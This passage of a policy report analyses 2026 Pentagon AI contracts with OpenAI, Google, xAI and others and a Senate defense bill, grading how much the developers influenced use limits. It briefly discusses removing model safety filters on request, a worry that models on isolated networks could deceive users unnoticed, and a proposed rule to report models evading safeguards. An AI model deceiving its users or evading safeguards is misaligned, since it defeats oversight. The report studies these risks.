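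Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought that the new language, "if executed in good faith", went beyond current law. He co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, so he had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI. But he also described, in comments quoted by thezvi, how a determined Pentagon lawyer could get around the language. FISA defines surveillance as acquiring communications, so the lawyer could claim that analyzing data the department already owns is not surveillance. A single search might not count as "tracking" or "monitoring" if those words mean following someone over time.

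Laperruque makes a related argument that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may not cover incidental collection. Intelligence agencies often collect Americans' data while pursuing foreigners and describe this as incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the command obtained data on nearly a million Americans, perhaps without deliberately tracking any of them.

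In the earlier example, a defense office searches the purchased location records of a million people. On an ordinary reading, the amendment forbids this search because the office is deliberately using purchased data to monitor Americans. On Carson's hostile reading, the amendment would allow it because the office is searching data it already holds. The public text does not define the terms that would show which reading is correct.

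Some evidence suggests that the department prefers the narrow reading. According to thezvi, it insisted in its last talks with Anthropic on being able to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. It then accepted OpenAI's amendment within days. It may have changed its mind, but it may also have thought the new wording still allowed such analysis.

The former CIA lawyer points out that the amendment's protection of "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners on temporary visits. OpenAI's policy is broader. *Principles for National Security Partnerships* defines mass domestic surveillance to include non-citizens within a government's jurisdiction, and covers analysis as well as collection, though only if it is "unauthorized or unconstrained".

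OpenAI also said that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the models without a new agreement. This limit would go beyond existing law, but it does not appear in the two sentences OpenAI published, and Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract. Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could get another military office to run a search on its behalf, or use the models through a joint task force.

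### Who controls the safety systems

OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protections around the models. These include classifiers, programs that check requests or answers for signs of prohibited use. OpenAI says it can run and update the classifiers, which lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines.

Such control could be stronger than any promise in the contract, because a filter can block a request before it is carried out. Tillipman (2026) argues in a law school paper that this control may constrain the military more than the written exceptions Anthropic wanted. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI close to those it refused from Anthropic.

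But the published excerpt permits all lawful purposes and does not mention this discretion, so whether the permission or the discretion prevails would depend on the unpublished text. The March amendment helps OpenAI on domestic surveillance, because if such surveillance breaches the contract, a filter that blocks it enforces the contract. OpenAI has no equally good basis for blocking an autonomous weapon that the department's policy allows.

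Altman suggested that the arrangement depended on goodwill when he told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". President Trump's June 2026 memorandum could weaken OpenAI's position further because it requires companies to get approval before altering models in military use. It is unclear whether updating a separate classifier counts as altering the model.

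The agreement also provides for OpenAI staff with security clearances. OpenAI presents them as a safeguard, with engineers helping the government and safety researchers "in the loop". The contract document that Biddle obtained describes a more ordinary role for the engineers, who help government employees install and use the system and can work in "warfighting support settings" such as the combatant commands. An engineer in a command might notice and report misuse, but the quoted text does not require reporting or give the engineer power to stop the misuse. Altman told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

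The "System Oversight" section of the same document is blacked out. It could contain OpenAI's right to monitor use, or the department's right to supervise OpenAI. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this does not show that OpenAI negotiated better protection, because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

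The Pentagon also seems to have wanted OpenAI's models to refuse less often. One of the released documents, a version of the contract labeled P00003, requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept reported that OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on February 6 in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of P00003.

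Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder, because an analyst studying bomb makers needs some answers that a public chatbot should withhold. Even so, a low refusal rate is a risky target. For example, a model that should refuse 2% of all requests but refuses only 0.5% is answering at least three-quarters of the requests it should refuse.

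OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to the wording. He said the document appeared to be an earlier draft by the department, which agreed to remove the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.

The government's account changed several times. The Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft but was not sure. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later, the Justice Department lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

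Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss then said that the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if the phrase was in the February 6 version but not the February 27 version. In that case, OpenAI's claim that it never agreed would be false. The February 27 document has the same heading on mission models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it, so similar wording could also remain there.

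Outsiders usually see only the finished rule, not what a supplier persuaded the government to delete. Here, the government released what may be its own earlier proposal. If it also releases a signed P00003 without the phrase and confirms that OpenAI objected, this would be a documented case of a frontier developer getting language removed from a Pentagon contract. Both sides say the phrase is absent, but only OpenAI has explained why, so the grade for now is "probable".

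### Grades for each clause

The grades below concern OpenAI's influence on its own contract. No clause is graded "documented", because the Pentagon has not publicly credited OpenAI with any wording. According to thezvi, the agreement contained much or all of the language that Anthropic had rejected, so the Pentagon may have drafted much of the agreement.

| Clause | New limit or existing rules? | OpenAI's influence |
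|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Existing rules, with a testing standard that may be fixed at 2023 | Possible |
| High-stakes decisions | Existing rules, but the subject matches OpenAI's third red line | Probable |
| Surveillance, February 27 | Existing law | Possible |
| Surveillance, March 2 | New limit on purchased data, if read in the ordinary way | Probable |
| No use by intelligence agencies | New limit, if the contract contains it | Possible |
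| OpenAI's control of its safety systems, and cloud-only use | New limits in practice, if the contract protects them | Possible |
| Embedded engineers | Technical help, with no stated power to stop a use | Possible |
| "System Oversight" | Unknown | Possible |
| Removal of "minimal refusal rates" | Frees OpenAI from an obligation | Probable |

None of these terms is known to have become a rule for the whole department, so OpenAI's influence on department-wide use limits through this agreement is graded "none found".

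### Do the limits permit whatever is legal?

Many critics concluded that OpenAI had agreed to "any lawful use" while describing the terms as stricter. OpenAI employee Leo Gao called the guardrails "not really operative except as window dressing", according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. A State Department official wrote that the contract permits "all lawful use", as University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026) noted.

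The former CIA lawyer adds that "lawful" is an especially weak standard in national security because courts have decided few cases in the field. The department can therefore often make a respectable argument that a new use is legal, and a use that is only arguably illegal would not clearly breach the contract.

OpenAI replied that the contract was only one layer of protection, along with existing law, the safety stack, cloud-only use and its own staff. It said it was confident that the department could not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms. In September 2026 Evans repeated that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines.

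The critics are largely right about the February text, which mostly prohibits what other rules already prohibited. Their argument is weaker against the March amendment, which can be read as forbidding a practice the government considers legal. Tillipman also points out that repeating a law in a contract can change the remedy. OpenAI could not normally sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim a breach of its own agreement.

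OpenAI's argument about layers is harder to assess because the most important layers depend on contract terms it has not published. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clear up the confusion. He thought OpenAI might know that its red lines were "fake", or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. Mulligan wrote that she did not feel obliged to share the contract's language.

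OpenAI's wording on weapons has also moved closer to the Pentagon's. In its principles for national security work, which it calls an "evolution" in its approach, OpenAI opposes the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". The principles do not require a human decision on every action or rule out targeting. "Appropriate human judgment" closely resembles the wording in Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon's policy may have influenced OpenAI's on this point.

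### Regulation by contract

Tillipman notes that contractors routinely limit what the government does with their products, and she does not object to that. She objects to "regulation by contract" because such agreements now determine how the military may conduct surveillance or use lethal force.

The parties to a contract can change it in private, without the public debate that laws go through in Congress. The public learned of new surveillance terms in OpenAI's agreement from Altman's posts on X, after a user boycott and an open letter from employees of OpenAI and Google. The pressure may have improved the terms, but the outcome depended on which issues attracted attention. The March amendment did not change the weapons clause.

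Enforcement is also slow, because a dispute might take months or years to resolve. Even if OpenAI ended the agreement after a breach, it might not be able to withdraw the technology. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude, so the administration would have used government powers to keep it until there was a replacement.

The administration is removing many standard purchasing rules to make buying faster, so more depends on what each company negotiates. Tillipman thinks the larger failure is that the government does not secure enough protection for itself, such as audit rights and information about how the systems work. She thinks punishing Anthropic makes this worse, because companies afraid to negotiate will not object when the government's terms are inadequate for either side.

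The best reply is that Congress had not settled these questions when the department needed a contract, and a limit in a contract is better than none. The former CIA lawyer, who also wants new statutes, suggests that contracts would work better if they set procedures instead of repeating the law. A developer could review new kinds of use and withdraw its model from those it considered wrong. But this would give the company a say over individual uses, which was Michael's main complaint about Anthropic. Trump's June memorandum, which bars companies from disabling deployed models, would also make withdrawal difficult.

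## Google, xAI and the agreements of 2026

Google and xAI also agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks. Unlike OpenAI, neither published any of its contract language or took a public stand over the terms. Information about the agreements comes from news reports, a Google researcher who resigned, and the documents The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

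Google used to have its own list of prohibited work. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let its Maven contract lapse and published AI principles. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, the company promised not to pursue weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, or surveillance that violates international norms.

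The wording allowed much military work, since a general-purpose language model is not made mainly to injure anyone, even if an officer later uses it to choose targets. The list was also Google's own policy, so the company could change it without asking a customer.

Google dropped the list on February 4, 2025. In its new principles, it instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025). The change came 11 months before Hegseth's "any lawful use" order, so the order cannot have caused it. But it left Google with no published ban to break when the Pentagon asked for those terms.

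In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026) writes that Hassabis told staff that the principles "haven't changed" and that Google weighs whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

Google's internal reviews sometimes stop a project. In February 2026 the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. Reviewers can judge a project like that because its purpose is clear from the start. But as Turner points out, they can't weigh the harms of a model on a classified network if nobody tells them how the military uses it.

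### xAI accepts "all lawful use"

xAI signed first. On February 23, four days before Anthropic's deadline, a defense official confirmed that the military could use xAI's Grok model in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard and did not respond to requests for comment. xAI merged with SpaceX in early 2026, which is why the Pentagon's later announcements name SpaceX.

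No limit on the military's use of Grok has been made public. Biddle reported that the released xAI and Google papers have no oversight section, but as of September 8, 2026, the government had not released either company's agreement for classified networks. The grade for xAI's influence on use limits is "none found", but it rests on weak evidence because the unreleased agreement is the document most likely to contain such a limit.

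### What Google agreed to

Google signed its agreement at 4 p.m. on April 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). More than 600 employees had just signed a protest letter. The Information first reported the terms, and Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes several of them.

The agreement allows the use of Google's AI for "any lawful governmental purpose". It states that the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including systems that choose targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Another clause gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

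Google's passage on weapons is broader than OpenAI's. OpenAI's clause applies only where an existing rule requires human control, while Google's has no such condition and mentions target selection. Google's might have been the stricter of the two if it had said "shall not". But it says "should not", and Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote on X that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, as Transformer reported.

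It is also unclear whether "without appropriate human oversight" applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the sentence does not even discourage mass surveillance that has appropriate human oversight.

Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The government could ask for stricter filters, for example on a chatbot that handles medical records, but the requirement matters more when a filter blocks something the military wants to do. Bullock reads the agreement as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that interferes with a lawful purpose.

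In the earlier example, a defense office searches a million people's purchased location records. On an ordinary reading, OpenAI's March amendment forbids that search. Google's agreement at most advises against it, and if a filter blocked the search, Google would have to help the office get past the filter.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as calling Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock was more cautious because less of OpenAI's contract is public, and the unpublished part might undermine its assurances.

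Google's influence is graded "possible" for the "should not" passage and "none found" for a binding use limit. A Google spokesperson described the company's position in almost the same words as the passage, but only after Google had signed, and called that position a "private and public sector consensus". The Pentagon may have supplied the language, since the word "appropriate" recalls its Directive 3000.09.

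### What Google could see

Google told Bloomberg that it was giving the Pentagon API access, which lets other software send requests to a model. Commercial customers' requests normally go to the developer's own servers, where the developer can scan them for misuse. Turner doubts that this happens with classified work. He thinks Google more likely installs Gemini on computers inside a secure government network that sends nothing back to Google. This is a plausible guess, because a military would not want to send its plans to a company's ordinary data centers.

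If Turner is right, Google cannot tell when someone ignores the "should not" passage. He also worries that the model itself could deceive its users. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception. On an isolated network, trained military staff would have to read it instead, and Turner doubts that they will be in place by default. The agreement's known terms do not address this.

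### Why Google got less than OpenAI

OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Google signed two months later and apparently got weaker terms than OpenAI. Nobody has published the drafts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon refused to give Google the same terms or Google did not ask for them.

Google had at least one detailed alternative, a 25-page proposal by Turner that included contract language and a seven-person review body. The body would report each year to the company's AI staff on any advice that executives had overruled. Hassabis referred Turner to senior policy staff, but Turner never received an evaluation, and Google signed about four weeks later. Turner infers from the final terms that no senior executive threatened to resign over them, which is plausible, but he was not in the negotiations.

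Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He argues that Google could then have refused to sign, and that a second refusal by a large company would have encouraged others. By late April, however, the Pentagon already had agreements with xAI and OpenAI and had shown, in its treatment of Anthropic, what might happen to a company that refused. If Google had refused, it would have given up the work with little prospect of changing the rule.

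Employees had less influence than in 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Project Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had since closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organize. Employees' objections may still have slowed the deal. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because its researchers had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. If so, the employees delayed the agreement but did not visibly change its terms. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that researchers were still leaving over the Pentagon work in October.

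### The eight companies of May 1

Four days after Google signed, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle for "lawful operational use". The deals cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's security grades for Secret and Top Secret data, according to NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* (2026).

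The companies sell different things. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud services, and Nvidia mainly makes chips, though it also releases open models. Reflection, a startup founded in 2024 by former DeepMind researchers, had not announced a commercial product, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

Nvidia's reported terms are the most permissive. A person familiar with the agreement told Bloomberg that Nvidia had promised not to impose any usage policy or license that restricts the Pentagon beyond what the law requires. The person said the agreement covers the development of autonomous weapons (Bloomberg, in Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The Pentagon promised to respect Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights, but the person described no mechanism for checking that it does.

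The person also quoted the phrase "full and effective use of their capabilities in support of Department missions". The Pentagon's announcement uses the same words about model developers in general, so the department probably wrote them, and they may appear in other companies' agreements.

| Company | Known or reported use limits | Do they bind the Pentagon? | Company's power over safeguards or uses |
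|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Surveillance and autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight" | No, they state an intention | No veto; must help adjust filters on request |
| SpaceX (xAI) | None public | Not applicable | Unknown |
| Nvidia | None beyond existing law | Only as existing law does | Agreed to impose no restrictions of its own |
| OpenAI | Surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | Partly, but most repeat existing rules | Says it controls its own filters |
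| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Reflection | None public | Unknown | Unknown |

Two other reports describe safeguards without naming the company. In an Associated Press article carried by SecurityWeek, a source said one agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The Washington Post reviewed part of an agreement in which the department commits to a Biden-era policy on human oversight, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That policy is presumably the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, in which case the Pentagon was agreeing with a supplier to follow its own rules. The grade for supplier influence on both passages is "none found".

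Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth in July for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether he had offered any company narrower terms than he offered Anthropic. In a letter to the seven companies other than OpenAI, Warren (2026) asked whether their staff could see the military's queries and whether they could stop a use that crossed a red line. She wrote that nobody could assess the safeguards without the contracts, which neither side had released.

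One official told Bloomberg that the department also wanted to avoid depending on a single company "or set of limitations". Having several suppliers leaves each one less able to insist on its own terms.

### GenAI.mil

Most military staff will encounter these companies' models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. It opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. On launch day, staff saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". DefenseScoop found that the department had rushed the launch and that some staff had not heard of the platform, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounted in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*.

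The department added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, almost nine months later. Claude never arrived because of the dispute with Anthropic.

By May 1, 1.3 million people had used the platform, and by the end of August 1.7 million had, or about 57% of a workforce of 3 million. Both figures count anyone who has ever tried it. The department reported "tens of millions of prompts" in the first five months. Even 90 million prompts would average only about 69 for each of the 1.3 million users, or three a week. Warren complained that the department cited usage as evidence of success, since usage does not show whether the answers were any good.

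ChatGPT went through months of security testing before approval, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok both cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The impact levels concern whether a system can hold data safely, so a chatbot could pass and still invent a regulation when a clerk asks about travel expenses. Warren asked what tests the department runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models, which the announcements do not explain.

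The department does train some users. In July 2026 a GenAI.mil task force from CDAO taught sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. One official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. The Marine Corps guidance of 2024, by contrast, concentrates on checking what AI produces, and it presumably still applies to Marines who use the platform.

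Little of the security testing or training can be traced to a supplier. The impact levels are the Pentagon's own system, and CDAO's task force ran the training in Hawaii. Google promised seminars on responsible AI in its 2025 contract, but no public evidence connects those seminars to GenAI.mil. Supplier influence on the security tests and training is graded "none found".

A better candidate for developer influence is the promise that data entered into ChatGPT's military version will stay within that version's environment and won't be used to train OpenAI's models. OpenAI already offered business customers a similar term. But the Pentagon also had its own reasons to insist on one, since it had warned staff since 2023 about pasting sensitive information into public chatbots. This report therefore grades developer influence on the term as "possible".

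### Who decides what a military model refuses

Officials describe the new versions as tailored to the military, but public descriptions mostly cover their features. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file storage and custom assistants, and Grok for Government lets users choose how long the model reasons. Neither the Pentagon nor the companies have published which requests these versions refuse, or how often.

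Some tailoring for military users is reasonable. A unit that cleans up after chemical attacks needs to know how a nerve agent breaks down in soil, which a public chatbot may decline to explain. Somebody has to decide how far such exceptions go. Google has to adjust its settings on request, while OpenAI says it controls its own and rejected the clause on "minimal refusal rates" that The Intercept found.

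How much Google has to change may depend on whether a refusal comes from a separate filter or from the model itself. An engineer can switch off a filter fairly quickly. If the model learned to refuse during training, Google would have to retrain and retest it. News reports mention "safety settings and filters", which suggests the easier change, but Bullock's reading also covers safeguards within the model.

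In a February message to colleagues, Turner cited reporting that Google had already "removed some model-level restrictions" for the Pentagon's unclassified work. If that is accurate, GenAI.mil users may have had a less restricted Gemini months before Google signed its classified agreement in April, with no public rule on which requests the model should still refuse.

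## Congress and the 2027 defense bill

By the fall of 2026, none of the use limits that Anthropic or OpenAI wanted had become a Pentagon-wide rule. Congress could impose one by law, which would also narrow what every "any lawful use" contract permits.

Congress usually legislates on the Pentagon's use of AI in the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law on defense policy and spending. The 2026 act mainly set up ways to oversee AI. The Senate's draft for 2027 would also ban some uses.

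### Duties under the 2026 act

Section 1533 of the 2026 act created a team from several Pentagon offices to write assessment and oversight requirements for AI models. The team must produce a standard framework for assessing models already in use and guidance for evaluating future ones, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The act also set security requirements for the AI the department buys, to protect against model theft and poisoned training data. The Institute for Law & AI lists three other measures: a steering committee on the future of AI, "sandboxes" for testing, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

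None of these measures rules out a particular military use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote that it had advocated directly for the security requirements. No frontier developer is known to have made a similar claim, so the grade for developers' influence on the 2026 provisions is "none found".

### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 on June 10, 2026, to approve its draft of the 2027 act, as Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reported. The main AI provision, section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" while keeping appropriate human oversight.

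Under section 1647, personnel would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders would need to have "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The second phrase means that a commander or operator understands the situation in which a weapon is operating, can supervise or stop it, and can make sure it complies with the law. The section also requires that people be able to shut off a deployed system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. But it requires the broader ability to supervise a weapon or intervene during a mission only "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that a weapon designed to work without a radio link does not need this broader ability, though the shutoff rule would make that argument harder.

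Under the section, weapons whose failure would pose a moderate or high risk to human life must meet all 12 testing requirements, which include looking for unexpected behavior and testing again after changes. Less dangerous weapons must meet only the relevant requirements. The Pentagon's operational test office would be in charge of the testing, although the department has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

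Each weapon would also need a review before development and another before fielding. Directive 3000.09 already requires both, with approval from three senior officials. The Senate draft would give the decision to one official, who would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That official would be the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering or someone else chosen by the Secretary. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is the under secretary and oversees the board that waives barriers to AI adoption. He could therefore conduct the reviews, although the board could not waive them because they would be required by statute.

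Finally, section 1647 bans three uses of AI unless another statute allows them:

- deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon;
- monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States, or analyzing information about them, in ways the Constitution does not permit;
- using lethal force through an autonomous weapon without appropriate levels of human judgment.

### Exceptions that could matter more than the bans

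The draft exempts ten kinds of system from the reviews, and most of the exemptions resemble the directive's. One would cover the earlier example of a ship facing a swarm of armed drones. The crew could let software choose which drones to shoot down, provided an operator supervised it.

The section has no waiver clause, whereas the directive lets the Deputy Secretary waive reviews in cases of urgent military need. But a rule of construction at the end could have much the same effect. Under that rule, nothing in the section may prevent "the lawful use of military capabilities" or the rapid deployment of AI in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war. The committee wrote this in a year when the United States had been at war with Iran, so the Pentagon could realistically have occasion to use it. The committee called the section temporary but gave no end date.

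It is unclear how far section 1647 would apply to language models. The section goes beyond the directive by covering AI that helps validate a target or supports the decision to attack it. That could include a model that advises an officer on whether a building is a legitimate target. However, the exemptions include systems "that are not weapon systems". The department could claim that a model running on an analyst's computer is exempt from both the reviews and the tests.

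The surveillance ban has a similar problem, because it may not cover the software most likely to be used for surveillance. The section's "requirements" apply only to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. A model that searches phone records is neither, so the ban would not apply to it if the ban counts as a requirement. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the committee presumably intended the ban to have some effect.

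Even if the committee fixes the mistake, the ban would be narrow. It applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", which would include data from brokers, but it exempts activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If the department's lawyers are right that the search in the earlier example is legal, Section 1647 would allow the department to search a million people's purchased location records.

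### The developers' limits and the Senate text

The table compares section 1647 with the limits that the two companies sought.

| Limit | Who sought it | What section 1647 would do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic | Allow it with appropriate human judgment, tests and reviews | Weaker |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | OpenAI | Turn the directive's standard of human judgment into law | Similar standard, stronger legal force |
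| No mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic | Ban unconstitutional surveillance of people in the United States, with an exemption for lawful activities | Weaker |
| No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | OpenAI | Cover data from any source and non-citizens in the country, with the same exemption | Weaker, but protects more people |
| No automation of high-stakes decisions that require human approval | OpenAI | Nothing | Absent |
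| Developer's control over its own filters | OpenAI | Nothing | Absent |
| No use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch | Not among either company's disputed limits | Ban it | Stronger |

In the earlier example of the Navy's drone boats, the Navy violates the directive if it skips a senior review today, but under section 1647 it would violate a statute. A supplier could then argue that the use was unlawful and therefore not covered even by an "any lawful use" contract.

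Section 1647 would not stop the Pentagon from excluding a supplier that insists on stricter terms. The appeals court's September ruling, reported by Reuters, also left that power in place. Section 1646 of the draft would give Congress some information about such decisions by requiring CDAO to brief it on which models the office planned to add to or remove from GenAI.mil, and to explain any later changes to the plan within 30 days. The section is also meant to bring in more models from small businesses, which would give the frontier developers more competition.

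### Stricter bills and a sparer House text

The Senate committee took most of its language from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and a good deal from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to the Arms Control Association. All four are Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

Section 1647 leaves out some of the stricter provisions. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would bar the department from fielding a weapon that chooses and attacks targets without human supervision until the director of the operational test office certifies it. Testers would first have to attack the system, for example by jamming it. Section 1647 instead gives the final review to Michael's office, but it keeps Kelly's proposal for a central record of failures and near misses,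 modeled on aviation safety reporting.

The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Chris Coons' office explains that Coons and Reed wanted a manual override until AI systems became about as reliable as manned ones. Section 1647 has no such reliability threshold.

Other bills are closer to what Anthropic wanted, or more relevant to language models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), would cover weapon systems in which AI only recommends targets or courses of action.
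- A bill from Representative Don Beyer's office, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would require human oversight, human approval or a "human-in-the-loop" (a person who takes part in the decision) for any intentionally lethal use. For five years, an operator would also have to check each target against a source that did not come exclusively from AI. There is an exception for missile defense.
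- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June bill would ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, not just the decision to launch them.

In October Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a bill to regulate suppliers with AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights and whether their models had evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. They would also have to report incidents such as the theft of model weights within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days. Section 1634 of the Senate's defense bill has a title very similar to the bill's.

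The four developers' 2025 agreements had ceilings above that threshold, but the sums known to have been committed at signing were far below it. Whether those agreements alone would qualify could therefore depend on which figure officials use. The bill would give the Pentagon more dependable information than the 2025 agreements do. Those agreements called for risk forecasts from the companies, but their public clauses set no deadlines for reporting problems.

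The House committee's version of the defense bill leaves much more to the Pentagon than the Senate's does. It tells the department to update its directive on autonomous weapons and to consider many of the subjects in the Senate text, but the Arms Control Association found it less specific and more deferential. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House as more favorable to industry in general and the Senate as sometimes more rigid.

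### Did the dispute produce the Senate text?

The best evidence that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic influenced the bill comes from the sponsors. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) describes the bill as coming after the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies" over their safeguards and bans on mass surveillance. The statement does not name Anthropic, but no other company fits the description. *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) also linked the Senate draft to the dispute.

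There is much less evidence that developers helped write the text. No known testimony, letter or lobbying report connects Anthropic or OpenAI to the wording of section 1647. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) came out in October, four months after the committee approved its draft.

Much of the section's wording came from the Pentagon. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the two-stage review and many of the exemptions date from the 2012 directive. The five general requirements closely follow the department's 2020 AI principles. The main change is that the committee replaced the "equitable" principle's promise to minimize unintended bias with "deliberate steps to ensure accuracy". The nuclear ban also predates the dispute, since members of both parties proposed one in 2023.

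Congress may have wanted to protect existing policy from the Trump administration. Hegseth's January strategy had cast doubt on the older rules, and on June 5 the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. But the order cannot be the reason the senators started writing their bills, because Kelly had introduced his the day before, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026). On the day of the order, Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported that Coons and Reed would introduce theirs the following week.

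The two explanations are compatible. The dispute probably gave senators a reason to act, and the directive gave them a text to adapt. The directive covers only weapons, so it explains the surveillance ban least well. The ban's subject matches one of Anthropic's two limits, and the sponsors' statement mentions mass surveillance. But the ban's reference to the origin of data could have several sources. OpenAI's March amendment covered purchased data, and some members of Congress had been trying to restrict such purchases since at least 2021.

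Anthropic's influence on the decision to legislate, and on the choice of surveillance as a subject, is therefore "probable". It was indirect and came through a public fight that Anthropic was losing at the Pentagon. Both companies' influence on the wording of the surveillance ban is "possible". For the weapons standard, the nuclear ban, the testing rules and the incident record, the grade for both is "none found".

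### Whether the limits belong in a statute

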